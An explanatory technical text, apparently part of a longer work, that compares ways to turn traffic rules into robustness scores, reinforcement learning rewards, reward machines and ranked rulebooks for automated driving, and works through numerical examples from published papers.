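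Smoothing removes the kinks that hinder the search, but it doesn't guarantee that the optimizer will find the best solution. More importantly for driving, it leaves the optimum unchanged. The worst moment and the choice of units still determine the score.

*Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (2026) smooths the verdict instead of the margin, using three truth values in place of two. A verdict has no units to convert, but it contains less information about how far the car is from a threshold.

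### Averaged robustness

Averages deal with locality more directly, because every snapshot contributes. A simple average is unreliable, however, because good moments can cancel out violations. In the overtaking example, the five scores average 0.78, so a driver who broke the rule for two snapshots would still get a positive score. An averaged measure needs some way to prevent this.

Researchers have proposed several averages for measuring how far a rule is kept or broken, including the one in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) and the arithmetic-geometric mean of Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta. According to Uzun and Açıkmeşe, each of these earlier averages has a drawback: some are still not differentiable everywhere, some need an extra condition to ensure the sign is right, and others work only for certain formulas.

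Uzun and Açıkmeşe use a newer measure, generalized mean-based smooth robustness, which treats kept and broken conditions differently. Apart from a small smoothing constant, "and" and "always" work as follows:

- If all the margins are positive, the score is their geometric mean.
- If any margin is negative, the score is minus the root mean square of the negative margins, with the positive ones counted as zero.

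The sign of the measure therefore always correctly shows whether the rule is kept or broken. For the five snapshot scores in the overtaking example, the measure is −0.41. A longer or more severe violation lowers the score further, so a planner scores higher by ending the violation early.

The geometric mean also solves part of the units problem. For example, one lawful trajectory might have margins of 1.3 m/s and 3 m, and another 2 m/s and 1.8 m. The ordinary minimum ranks the second higher if speed is in m/s and the first higher if it is in km/h. The geometric mean ranks the first higher either way (1.97 to 1.90 in m/s, 3.75 to 3.60 in km/h), because the conversion multiplies every score by the same factor. This holds only for formulas made of "and" and "always", and only while the car keeps all the rules. Once it breaks two rules with different units, the choice of units can affect the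 ranking again.

However, averaging dilutes short violations. If a car is 3 m too close in one of 300 snapshots and exactly at the safe distance in the others, it scores −0.17. A car that is 20 cm too close the whole time scores worse, at −0.20. Most people would probably worry more about the first car, and the ordinary minimum does rank it as worse. The better measure therefore depends on whether the designer is more concerned about brief dangers or persistent bad habits.

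Chang and colleagues tested how much such a choice matters. Their default score for clearance to other vehicles uses the worst moment, and an alternative sums the violations over time, as a per-step reward would. They compared both scores with human judgements of pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios, using a ranked set of rules.

| Version of the rules | Agreement with human preferences | Pairs with a different preferred trajectory |
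|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.97% | – |
| Clearance violations added up | 80.92% | 6 |
| "Front", "left" and "right" defined by the car's heading, not its future path | 81.63% | 23 |
| Correct side of the road judged by the car's centre, not its whole body | 78.95% | 69 |

Using the worst moment or the sum made almost no difference here, whereas redefining a predicate changed many more results. But clearance ranks below collisions and staying on the road in this set, so it often doesn't affect the outcome. The test also compares finished trajectories, while a planner that optimizes a score can exploit differences that rarely show up when people compare a few reasonable options.

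None of these measures shows how long a violation lasts in a form that is easy to read. Halder and colleagues propose a measure for automated driving that combines the spatial size of a violation with its duration. They also list earlier ways of combining the two, including weighted sums and products. A weighted sum requires choosing how many metres count as much as one second. A product has this trade-off built in, since it treats being 4 m too close for one second as equal to being 1 m too close for four seconds.

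### Model predictive robustness

The measures so far change how a formula combines its margins, whereas Lin and colleagues change the margins themselves. They criticize handwritten margins for reflecting only the present situation and not how the vehicles move. For example, a car 50 cm from the lane marking gets the same lateral margin whether it is driving parallel to the marking or about to cross it.

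Model predictive robustness instead asks how easily the predicate could change its value. The calculation has four steps:

1. Check whether the predicate is true or false now.
2. Sample 1,000 possible trajectories of the ego vehicle over the next 1.5 seconds. Each ends at a randomly chosen speed, lateral position and lateral speed, and the method discards those that the car could not drive. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths.
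3. At every time step, count the share of trajectories in which the predicate still has its current value. The average of these shares is P.
4. Rescale P with the lowest and highest values found in the data, P_min and P_max, and add a minus sign if the predicate is currently false.

For a true predicate, the result is:

robustness = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Scores therefore lie between −1 and 1. For "in the same lane", P_min is 0.19 and P_max is 0.99 when the predicate is true, so a car that stays in the lane in 60% of its sampled futures scores about 0.5. The scores have no units because speed, distance and lane position are all converted to shares of possible futures.

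The trained statistical model replaces the simulation on the road, where the other vehicles' future paths are unknown. It uses Gaussian process regression, which estimates a value from similar examples and gives the uncertainty of that estimate. If the estimate has the wrong sign, the software sets it to zero so that it can't contradict the yes-or-no predicate. The regression also makes the score smooth.

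They compared the result with the older, hand-normalized margins on 1,000 data points per predicate. The table shows some of the predicates.

| Predicate | Range of scores, older margin | Range, model predictive | Variance, older margin | Variance, model predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the same lane | 0.47 | 1.96 | 0.017 | 0.602 |
| Within a single lane | 0.18 | 1.98 | 0.001 | 0.080 |
| Cutting in | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
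| Keeps a safe distance | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.459 | 0.937 |
| Brakes abruptly | 0.43 | 2.00 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Keeps the lane's speed limit | 1.12 | 1.95 | 0.141 | 0.379 |

The new scores are more spread out for every predicate, which Lin and colleagues count as an advantage. The wider spread makes situations easier to tell apart, but the rescaling in the fourth step stretches the scores by design, so the spread doesn't show that they are in the right order. The evidence on relative speed is more convincing. Relative speed strongly affects the new score for "in the same lane", as one would expect, but has no effect on the older margin.

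The stretching is extreme for some predicates. When "brakes abruptly" is true, P varies only between 0.387 and 0.415 in the training data, so a change of one percentage point in P moves the score by 0.35. With 1,000 trajectories, sampling error could have a standard deviation of up to about 1.5 points, or about half of that range. The regression presumably smooths out much of this noise, but a score of 0.8 for braking doesn't mean the same as 0.8 for lane position.

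The sampled end speeds range from 17.25 m/s below the current speed to 17.25 m/s above it, all equally likely before the software discards the impossible ones. P is therefore a share of the sampled manoeuvres and doesn't measure how likely a driver is to choose them. A longer horizon or a narrower range of manoeuvres would change it. The rescaling also depends on highD, and where the data contain no example of a predicate being true or false, Lin and colleagues set the limits to 0 and 1.

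To test the measure in a planner, they subtracted a robustness term from its cost:

J = J_performance − λ · robustness( R_G1 ∧ R_G2 ∧ R_G3 )

The planner picks the collision-free trajectory with the lowest cost. In one example, it chooses among 450 six-second trajectories. The human driver ends up too close to the car ahead, whereas the planner brakes earlier under either measure. It brakes harder with the older margins.

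The planner beat the human drivers far more often with the new measure than with the older margins (88.23% against 53.95% of trajectories), but the average improvement was similar, at 51.84% and 48.08%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because each planner was scored with the measure it had optimized. It would be fairer to count how many trajectories from each planner broke a rule, since the sign shows this and is the same under both measures, but the paper doesn't report that count.

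The planner still combines the three rules with the ordinary minimum, so the result reflects only the rule with the lowest score. Someone also has to choose the weight λ that balances the rules against performance.

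## Using rule robustness as a reward

Lin and colleagues' planner compares complete six-second trajectories, so it can compute the robustness of each one before choosing. A reinforcement learning agent receives a reward after every action, before it has a complete trajectory to score, but the formula applies to the whole drive.

If the agent's reward at each step is the rule's margin and training maximises the total, the agent can be rewarded for breaking the rule. The table shows two cars over three snapshots, under a rule that requires a safe distance at all times.

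| | Margins (m) | Sum | Robustness of "always" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 10, 10, −1 | 19 | −1 |
| Second car | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 2 |

The summed reward is higher for the first car, even though it ends up too close, because its large early gaps outweigh the later violation. A discount factor of 0.99 per step gives totals of 18.9 and 5.9, so the ranking doesn't change. Discounting also reduces the weight of distant violations, and one 200 steps ahead counts for only 13% of its size.

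Capping the margins helps because distance beyond the cap adds no reward. In this example, any cap below 3.5 m gives the second car the higher reward. But if the first car keeps its 10 m margin for 149 snapshots before the same violation, and the second keeps 2 m throughout, the cap has to be below about 2.02 m. The right cap therefore depends on the length of the drive, which is irrelevant to the law on following distance.

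A designer can also treat every positive margin as zero, so that only violations affect the reward. The first car then scores −1 and the second scores 0, which is the maximum. However, a car that satisfies the rule by 1 cm scores the same as one that satisfies it by 10 m, and so does a parked car. The reward therefore needs another term to make the car drive, and a weight that sets how many metres of progress offset a metre of missing gap.

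Rewarding the agent for changes in the smallest margin so far makes the total reward exactly equal to the formula's score, as long as there is no discounting. The first car receives 10, 0 and −11, which add up to −1. The second receives 2, 0 and 0, which add up to 2. But the reward now depends on past margins. A margin of 5 m gives a reward of 0 if the smallest margin so far was 3 m, and −5 if it was 10 m.

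### Rewards that depend on the past

Standard reinforcement learning methods assume that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, which is part of the Markov property. Many traffic rules violate this assumption because compliance can depend on what the car did earlier. For example, suppose two cars cross a stop line at 2 m/s, one after standing still for three seconds and the other without stopping. Their positions, speeds and maps are identical at that moment, but only the first car satisfies R-IN1.

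If the reward is 0 for a lawful crossing and −1 for an unlawful one, and both are equally common in training, the agent learns to expect −0.5 from either. It also can't learn when to drive off, because a stationary car looks the same after half a second as after three. According to *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, a reward that depends on history in this way can destabilise training or even make it diverge, particularly in methods that estimate future reward.

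One remedy is to give the robustness of the whole drive as a single reward at the end of the episode. The first car in the table then receives −1 and the second receives 2, so they are ranked correctly. But the agent has to learn which actions mattered from one number, and a six-second highD episode with 25 steps per second contains 150 actions. The agent still needs a memory, because the final reward at a stop sign depends on how long it has already stood there.

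*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses a robustness interval, which gives the lowest and highest scores the formula could still reach before the drive ends. After margins of 10 and 10, the first car's "always" score could still end up at 10 or anywhere below. Once the margin falls to −1, the final score can be no higher than −1. A monitor can therefore report a violation of "always" as soon as it happens but can confirm compliance only when the drive ends. For this reason, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues advise against using the running score of a long formula as a reward.

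### Adding recent history to the state

Another remedy, used by Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, is to extend the state with a finite window of earlier states. The formula's time intervals determine how long the window must be. With enough history, the two cars at the stop line are in different states, and the reward is again a function of the state.

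The state space grows quickly with the length of the window. Basic Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate of future reward for every combination of state and action. If a single snapshot can take 100 distinguishable values, there are 100³⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible histories over three seconds at ten snapshots per second. A neural network doesn't need such a table, but its input still grows. If the agent observes the position and velocity of its own car and three neighbours (16 numbers), the three-second recovery period after a cut-in requires 1,200 numbers at highD's frame rate.

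In principle, no fixed window is long enough for R-IN1, because its "once" operator has no time limit. Most of the stored history would also be useless. To judge a crossing, the agent only needs to know whether the car has completed its stop, and during the stop it needs to know how much time has passed.

### Reward machines

A reward machine stores only that kind of information. It is a small automaton that moves from one state to another when certain events occur and pays a reward for each transition. Icarte and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. For a stop sign with a three-second stop, a reward machine could look like this:

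| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | The car stands still just before the line | Waiting, with the clock at zero | 0 |
| Waiting | The car moves too early | Approaching | 0 |
| Waiting | The clock reaches three seconds | Free to go | 0 |
| Approaching | The car passes the line | Approaching | −1 |
| Free to go | The car passes the line | Approaching | 0 |

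The agent observes the machine's state and clock along with the traffic scene, so it can distinguish a completed stop from a rolling one. The machine restarts after each crossing, so a stop at one sign doesn't count at the next, whereas under R-IN1 it can. But a car that never crosses the line also earns the maximum reward of 0, so the designer still has to add a reward for moving on.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use short STL formulas as the events and longer ones only to evaluate the trained agent over whole episodes. Several machines can run in parallel, and the total reward is a weighted sum of their individual rewards. The method therefore solves the memory problem but still uses weights.

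Their first experiment shows how weak a reward at the end of an episode can be. In a grid world, the agent has to pick up a key and then open a door. The ordinary reward function gives a reward only for success, while the reward machine also tracks whether the agent has the key. The researchers trained agents with each one five times per grid size, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. On a 12 × 12 grid, agents trained with the reward machine averaged a reward of 0.98, and the others averaged 0.20, which is what one success in five runs would produce. On a 7 × 7 grid, where an agent can more easily find the door by chance, both averaged 0.97.

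A reward machine can still reinforce the wrong behaviour. In the second experiment, a cart balancing a pole had to visit region A and then stay in region B. It received 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 in B. Some agents stayed on A's side and received 2 points per step, much as Roach learned to wait at green lights. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart stayed on the wrong side for 300 steps. All ten training runs then reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas some policies had stayed at around 800 without the second machine.

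Their third experiment used highway-env, a simple driving simulator. The agent had to avoid collisions, drive fast and prefer the right lane. The formulas describe, for example, a car that stays too close to another for ten steps or stays out of the right lane for ten steps. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues tried several values for the rewards and penalties and found that changing the penalty for leaving the right lane changed how often the agent satisfied the right-lane formula. They present this as a convenient way to set priorities, and it is, but the designer still has to choose the numbers.

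The evaluation formula for the right lane is also very lenient. It requires the car to stay there for only 15 consecutive steps in a 100-step episode, so a car that spends the other 85 steps in the left lane satisfies it. High satisfaction rates would not show that the agent had learned anything like the German duty to keep right. The results appear as training curves, and the text gives no collision or violation rates.

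### Building the machine from the formula

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues design their reward machines by hand. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* instead constructs them from the STL formula, which removes one way the reward could differ from the formula. It first turns the formula into an automaton with clocks. Whenever an event creates a duty with a deadline, the automaton starts a new clock and stores it in a list. For example, each time a vehicle cuts in on a motorway, the automaton could start a separate clock to time how long the car takes to restore the safe distance.

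The machine gives a small reward at each step, which is lower while a duty is outstanding and stays lower after a deadline has passed. The paper proves that a policy with the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The proof guarantees much less for a policy with an expected return of 0.95, and policies in real traffic will rarely reach 1.

The paper also gives a reason not to maximise expected robustness, even when each drive is scored correctly. A policy that scores 10 on half its drives and −1 on the other half averages 4.5, while a policy that scores 2 on every drive averages 2. Maximising the average therefore selects the policy that breaks the rule half the time. This is the summation problem again, across drives instead of snapshots. The reward machine mainly rewards the probability of keeping the rule, and a larger margin affects the reward only through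 the assumed measurement noise.

The experiments cover five simulated control tasks, including cart-pole and several robot arms and hands, but no driving. In each task, a position signal had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3 without leaving the range from −6 to 6. In a harder version, the signal also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. The comparison agents received robustness as a reward at every step. Some took the last 5, 50 or 500 signal values as input, and others used a recurrent network, which learns what to remember.

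Without the deadline, the reward machines satisfied the formula more often than the other methods in every task except one, where the others were competitive. With the deadline, the other methods did much worse, while the reward machines still produced optimal or nearly optimal policies. Each method had 400,000 training steps and five runs per task.

The agents that saw 500 values had the entire episode's history, since no episode lasted longer. Their difficulties suggest that restoring the missing history isn't enough. Perhaps the network couldn't find the relevant moments in such a long input, or a running robustness score summed over the episode was the wrong thing to maximise. The experiment changed both the memory and the reward, so its results can't separate these explanations.

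The researchers also tested a version of their machine that used only yes-or-no predicates. It satisfied the formulas about as often as the version with graded predicates, which mostly achieved larger margins. A compact memory therefore seems to have mattered more than a graded score for keeping the rule. It is unclear whether this holds for traffic, because other drivers constantly change how difficult it is to comply.

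### Tubes around a lawful trajectory

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid both the history and the automaton. They first compute a tube, which is a region of permitted states for each moment of the task. Any trajectory that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. For a round tube, the reward at each step is:

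r = k · (radius of the tube − distance from its centre)

The reward is positive inside the tube, zero at its boundary and negative outside. The agent needs only the current state and the elapsed time as input, because the tube encodes the formula's deadlines.

The radius also caps the reward at each step, so the agent can't earn an unlimited amount by staying far from a violation. But the rewards are summed over the steps, so a trajectory that leaves the tube can still outscore one that stays inside. With k = 1 and a radius of 2 m, a trajectory that spends two steps at the centre and then leaves the tube by 1 m scores 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. A trajectory that stays 0.5 m inside the wall for all three steps scores only 1.5, although it is the only one of the two that is certain to satisfy the formula.

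Box-shaped tubes also reintroduce weights, because their reward sums the margins in every dimension and the designer sets a separate gain for each. In a cart-pole task, these gains determine how many metres of cart position count as much as one radian of pole angle.

Jagabathula and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled TurtleBot robot, a cart-pole and a simulated spacecraft. The robot had to reach two regions at set times while avoiding obstacles. Computing its tube took about a minute and training took about an hour. All three systems completed their tasks, but the cart briefly left its tube before returning. This doesn't prove that the cart violated the formula, because a tube usually excludes some trajectories that satisfy it. Jagabathula and colleagues see the recovery as an advantage over controllers that fail completely once they leave the tube. They acknowledge that even a brief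 exit could cause a collision, and leave strict guarantees to future work.

None of the three tests involved driving, and traffic would be harder for this method. The obstacles in the robot's task had known positions, so the researchers could compute the tube in advance. But the region where a car keeps a safe distance moves with the vehicle ahead, so software would have to predict that vehicle's movements and recompute the tube whenever the prediction was wrong.

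### Three motorway rules among sixteen reward terms

In an earlier experiment with the German rules themselves, *Graph-Based Autonomous Driving with Traffic-Rule-Enhanced Curriculum Learning*, Peiss, Wohlgemuth and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to drive to a given position in recorded motorway traffic from the highD dataset. They calculated a robustness score for each of the rules on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed, scaled to between −1 and 1. At each step, the agent observed these three scores and also received them as rewards.

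Observing the scores also gives the agent some memory. The safe-distance rule depends on whether another car has cut in recently, so its current score contains information that the positions and speeds don't. However, the score doesn't directly show how much of the recovery period remains.

Peiss and colleagues trained the agent with two curricula, each a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks. The first began with almost no other vehicles and added more in each of four stages, while the second used dense traffic from the start. In both, the final stage placed the goal on a random lane, so the agent often had to change lanes. The researchers ran each curriculum with and without the rule scores.

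The full reward has 16 terms, of which the rules supply three. Some of the others are:

| Term | Value before weighting | Weight in the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 4 | 1 |
| Collision | −4 | 1 in the first curriculum, 0.5 in the second |
| Leaving the road | −4 | 1 |
| Changing lane | −2 | 1 in the first curriculum, 0.25 in the second |
| Each traffic rule, per step | −1 to 1 | 0.02 |

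The agent receives the rule rewards, each with a weight of 0.02, 25 times per second. The final goal is 100 m away, which takes 83 steps at the starting speed of 30 m/s. Over those steps, before discounting, one rule can contribute up to 1.7 points and all three up to 5, compared with 4 points for the goal. The same weight would have a larger effect if the episode were longer or the simulation used smaller steps. For example, halving the step length without changing the weight doubles the importance of the traffic rules relative to a collision.

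Adding the rule information helped the agents reach the goal in both curricula and made the transitions between stages smoother. In the second curriculum, it also kept more cars on the road. Collision avoidance stayed about the same in the first curriculum and became slightly worse in the second, which is disappointing because the rules include a safe distance. The collision penalty in the second curriculum was only −2 after weighting, so the rule rewards may have distracted the agent from it, but the agent without rule information had the same penalty and did slightly better.

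Peiss and colleagues compared the agents by total reward, goals reached, cars leaving the road and collisions, but didn't report how often each agent broke the three rules. The experiment therefore shows that rule scores can help an agent learn to drive to a goal, but not that the agent drives more lawfully. It also can't show whether the benefit came from observing the scores or from receiving them as rewards, because the researchers added both at once. The total rewards aren't directly comparable, since the agents with rule scores could earn points that the others could not.

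The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and didn't brake when the agent cut in, which made the task harder than real traffic in one respect. Peiss and colleagues describe their weights as carefully tuned, so in this case the formulas supplemented a hand-made reward.

### A critic that scores trajectories for a planner

Many reinforcement learning methods train an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates the total future reward from a given state. A designer can train the critic with rule robustness as the reward, then replace the actor with a conventional motion planner that uses the critic's estimate as its cost function. This can help the planner account for violations beyond its planning horizon. For example, a planner that evaluates six seconds can't detect a violation in the seventh, but the critic may have learned that the situation at the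 end of the trajectory usually leads to one.

One planner for German motorways uses a critic in this way, with robustness for three StVO rules. Its experiments used 100 highD scenarios and 20,000 steps for each rule. The developers report explained variance, the share of the variation in future rewards that the critic's estimates account for, and heatmaps of those estimates. They conclude that the system can predict and prevent violations beyond the planning horizon, but give no violation counts.

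Explained variance is a reasonable test of the prediction half of that claim, but it is weak evidence of prevention. A critic can accurately predict that a car will soon be too close to the one ahead even when the planner has no better trajectory or gives more weight to something else. Counting violations with and without the critic in the same scenarios would test prevention.

The planner's reward gives robustness a weight of 10 and progress a weight of 8. The developers added the progress term because the critic's estimate otherwise fell as the car approached its goal. For example, if the car receives a robustness of 0.5 at each step and the discount factor is 0.99, the expected future reward is 31.7 with 100 steps left and 4.8 with ten steps left. The car drives equally lawfully in both situations, but the estimate is much lower near the goal because fewer steps remain in which to collect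 rewards. A planner guided by this estimate would favor staying away from the goal.

The problem comes from rewarding lawful driving. If the reward counted only violations, a lawful car's expected future reward would be 0 everywhere, so it would not drop near the goal. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't affect which drive is best when all drives have the same length, but it does when the car can end the episode early. Using robustness as the reward has a similar effect to adding a positive constant, because a positive margin rewards the agent for each lawful second.

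Nothing in the StVO supports a ratio of 10 to 8, so the designer still had to choose weights even with the formulas. Even if the progress term only corrected the estimate near the goal, too small a weight would leave the drop in place, and too large a weight would make the car put speed ahead of the rules. The suitable range depends on the episode length, the discount factor and the robustness scaling, so a designer who changes any of these would have to check the weights again.

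*Learning to Obey Traffic Rules Using Constrained Policy Optimization* (2022) encodes the rules as constraints on training instead of adding them to the reward, and reports that agents on highD learn to reach a goal region while following them. In constrained policy optimization, the agent typically maximises its ordinary reward subject to a limit on expected violations. The designer chooses the limit, and the training algorithm adjusts the penalty for violations to stay within it. A limit such as one second of tailgating per hour is much easier for a lawyer to assess than a weight of 0.02. But the limit applies to the average over many drives, so unlike a filter on the car's actions, it doesn't prevent a violation on any particular drive.

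## Ranking rules instead of weighting them

If designers rank the rules by priority, they don't have to decide how much of one violation equals how much of another. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) call such an ordered set a rulebook in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They developed the idea for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, which is owned by the automotive supplier Aptiv.

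Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives a trajectory a violation score, where zero means full compliance. Censi and colleagues pay particular attention to how the score changes after the car has broken the rule. If any speeding scores 1, a car that has to speed briefly gains nothing by slowing down again, so they suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A rulebook never excludes a trajectory outright, because sometimes the car has only bad options to choose from.

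In a total order, every rule has its own rank, and trajectories are compared lexicographically. The trajectory with the lower score on the top rule wins, and the next rule matters only if the two are tied. A partial order leaves some pairs of rules unranked. One trajectory is then at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

In one of their examples, a stationary obstacle stands in the lane and the car has four possible trajectories:

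| Trajectory | Ends behind the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Comes too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The rule against getting stuck ranks first and path length ranks last. If lane keeping and clearance stay unranked, b, c and d all beat a, and c beats d because it is shorter. b isn't ranked against c or d, so the manufacturer can choose. Ranking lane keeping above clearance gives the order b, c, d, a, while ranking clearance above lane keeping gives c, d, b, a. In planning tests for nuTonomy's Renault Zoe, the order of these two rules decided whether the car squeezed past a stationary vehicle inside its lane or crossed the line to give it more room.

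### A pedestrian and a solid line

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road. The car can brake in its lane and hit the pedestrian at 2 m/s, or swerve across a solid line into the empty neighbouring lane and miss. A weighted sum might include a penalty of 10 points per m/s of impact speed and 5 points per second spent across the line.

| Option | Impact speed | Time across the line | Weighted cost |
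|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 2 m/s | 0 s | 20 |
| Swerve and return at once | 0 | 3 s | 15 |
| Swerve, but pass a parked van before returning | 0 | 5 s | 25 |

If the car can return to its lane at once, the planner swerves. If a van blocks its return, the car hits the pedestrian, because two more seconds on the wrong side of an empty road make swerving score worse than the impact. Raising the pedestrian weight to 100 corrects this case, but the planner would still accept an impact at 0.2 m/s. With the pedestrian rule ranked above the line rule, the planner swerves every time, however long the van keeps the car on the wrong side.

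### The case for ranking

The review of driving rewards by Abouelazm and colleagues makes a similar argument about progress, citing an analysis by Knox and colleagues of a car blocked by a static obstacle. If the reward penalizes the car for every moment without progress, crashing can lose fewer points than waiting. With a penalty of one point per second and 50 points for a collision that ends the episode, an agent that expects to wait more than 50 seconds scores higher by crashing, ignoring discounting. Ranking collision avoidance above progress prevents this, because no amount of waiting can then outweigh a collision.

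A ranking is also easier to discuss in public than a set of weights. A lawyer or a pedestrians' association can object to putting lines before clearance much more easily than to the 10-to-8 ratio of weights in the German motorway planner that used a critic.

Another advantage of ranking is that the result doesn't depend on the choice of units, which can change a weighted sum or a minimum across rules. A lexicographic comparison only compares scores for the same rule, and the lower score stays lower whatever the unit.

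Halder and colleagues add that a weighted sum can't select some compromises. If three trajectories have violation scores of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0) on two rules, no choice of positive weights selects the middle one. The criticism is fair, but a lexicographic order never selects the middle one either, because it always picks the trajectory that violates the top-ranked rule least.

Abouelazm and colleagues object that a reinforcement learning method by Li and Czarnecki, which ranks lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort, needs a hand-tuned threshold for each goal and doesn't let two goals share a rank. They propose rulebooks as a threshold-free alternative. Rulebooks let rules share a rank, but they either leave the trade-offs between those rules open or bring weights back. Censi and colleagues allow designers to merge rules of equal rank into one, for instance by adding their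 scores with positive coefficients. In their test of a lane change near a junction, the coefficient that balances a late lane change against sharp turning determines the path. Rulebooks also need thresholds once the scores are continuous.

### A millimetre of a higher rule

Under a strict lexicographic order, the smallest difference on a higher rule outweighs any difference on a lower one. Suppose clearance ranks above lane keeping, and the required clearance from a parked car is 1 m. One trajectory stays in its lane and passes at 99.9 cm. Another passes at 1.5 m but spends four seconds entirely in the oncoming lane. The second ranks higher because the first falls 1 mm short of the required clearance, which is less than the sensors can measure. With continuous scores, exact ties are rare, so the lower rules rarely matter unless several trajectories fully satisfy the higher ones.

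Designers therefore add tolerances, for example by treating clearance scores within 1 cm of each other as tied. Someone has to choose that centimetre, and it works as an exchange rate within a narrow band. It can also make the comparison circular:

| Trajectory | Missing clearance | Time across the line |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 cm | 6 s |
| B | 0.8 cm | 4 s |
| C | 1.6 cm | 2 s |

A and B are tied on clearance, so B wins by spending less time across the line. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because their clearance differs by more than a centimetre. No trajectory beats both of the others, so the planner's choice may depend on the order in which it compares them.

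Rounding the scores to fixed levels prevents such circles. If shortfalls below 1 cm count as level 0 and those from 1 to 2 cm as level 1, B is the best of the three. But there is still a sharp cutoff, now at the boundary between levels. Shortfalls of 0.99 cm and 1.01 cm fall into different levels, and that difference again outweighs all lower-ranked rules.

### Turning the order back into one number

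Most optimizers and learning algorithms work with a single score. One alternative is the preemptive method, which minimizes the violation of the top-ranked rule, then minimizes the violation of the next rule without increasing that of the first, and so on. It requires solving one optimization problem per rule, often several times a second.

No single score can reproduce the order exactly when violations are continuous. Debreu proved in 1954 that no real-valued function can represent the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers. Each possible degree of violation of the top rule would need its own interval of scores to rank violations of the second rule, and the number line cannot fit that many separate intervals.

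Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, give up the severity of violations. Their order depends only on which rules a trajectory keeps. With three rules, a trajectory that keeps only the top one ranks above a trajectory that keeps only the other two. For N rules with robustness values ρ₁ to ρ_N, starting from the most important, the reward is:

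R(ρ) = Σᵢ₌₁ᴺ ( a^(N−i+1) · step(ρᵢ) + (1/N) · ρᵢ )

The step function is 1 if the rule is kept and 0 if it is broken. The second term adds up to the average robustness and distinguishes between trajectories that keep the same rules. Veer and colleagues prove that a trajectory with a better rank always gets a higher reward if a is greater than 2 and every robustness value lies between −a/2 and a/2.

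With a = 2.01, the value they use, keeping the three rules earns 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 points. The lower two total 6.05, 2.07 less than the top one, and the averages of two trajectories can differ by at most 2.01, too little to make up the difference. If a were 2, the lower two rules and the average could together equal the top rule.

Suppose the rules, from most to least important, are to avoid collisions, stay behind the solid line and keep a minimum speed. One trajectory narrowly avoids a collision but clearly breaks the other two rules, with robustness values of 0.05, −0.9 and −0.9. It scores 7.54. Another narrowly breaks the collision rule but easily keeps the other two, with values of −0.05, 0.9 and 0.9. It scores 6.63. The first trajectory correctly ranks higher because it keeps the most important rule.

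The step function has no useful gradient, so the planner replaces it with a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. The proof doesn't cover this version. With the steepness that Veer and colleagues use to illustrate the function (c = 30), the same two trajectories score 6.06 and 8.11, which reverses their order. In this example, the order is correct only if the collision margins are larger than about 0.09 in either direction. The paper rescales robustness with a constant, and if that constant were 5 m, 0.09 would be almost half a metre. The collision rule covers a zone of 10 m by 4 m around the other car, so a narrow violation doesn't necessarily mean contact.

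Ignoring severity matters most when a collision is unavoidable. If every option breaks the top rule, the exact reward is higher for a deep intrusion into the collision zone that stays behind the line (robustness −0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, reward 5.95) than for a slight one that crosses it (robustness −0.1, −0.1 and 0.5, reward 2.11). The rulebook of Censi and colleagues would rank the less severe collision higher.

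The planner evaluates 7,776 rough trajectories, picks the one with the highest reward and improves it with ten gradient steps. In six simulated scenarios with six or seven rules, this took about 0.1 s per plan, and at most 0.133 s, on a powerful desktop computer. These tests gave the planner the other cars' future movements. A planner that checked every combination of kept and broken rules could need 128 optimizations for seven rules.

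Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, in *Lexicographic Descent*, keep the severity of each violation and give up exactness at any finite stage. Their planner minimizes a weighted sum in which the lower rules gradually lose weight:

F(x, k) = r₀(x) + r₁(x)/λ(k) + r₂(x)/λ(k)² + …

Here r₀ is the violation of the top rule, k counts the optimization steps, and λ grows without limit. Suppose one trajectory violates only the top rule, by 0.01, and another violates only the second rule, by 1. The second trajectory is better under the rule order, but it is better under the sum only when λ exceeds 100. If the first trajectory violates the top rule by 0.0001 instead, λ has to exceed 10,000. Some λ is large enough for any given pair of trajectories, but no single value works for all pairs.

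The weights must not shrink too quickly either, or the lower-ranked rules stop guiding the search before it has found a good region. On a two-dimensional test problem with 10,000 random starting points, the search reached the lexicographic optimum from 2.5% of them with the fastest of three schedules, from 73.5% with a slower one, and from all of them with the slowest.

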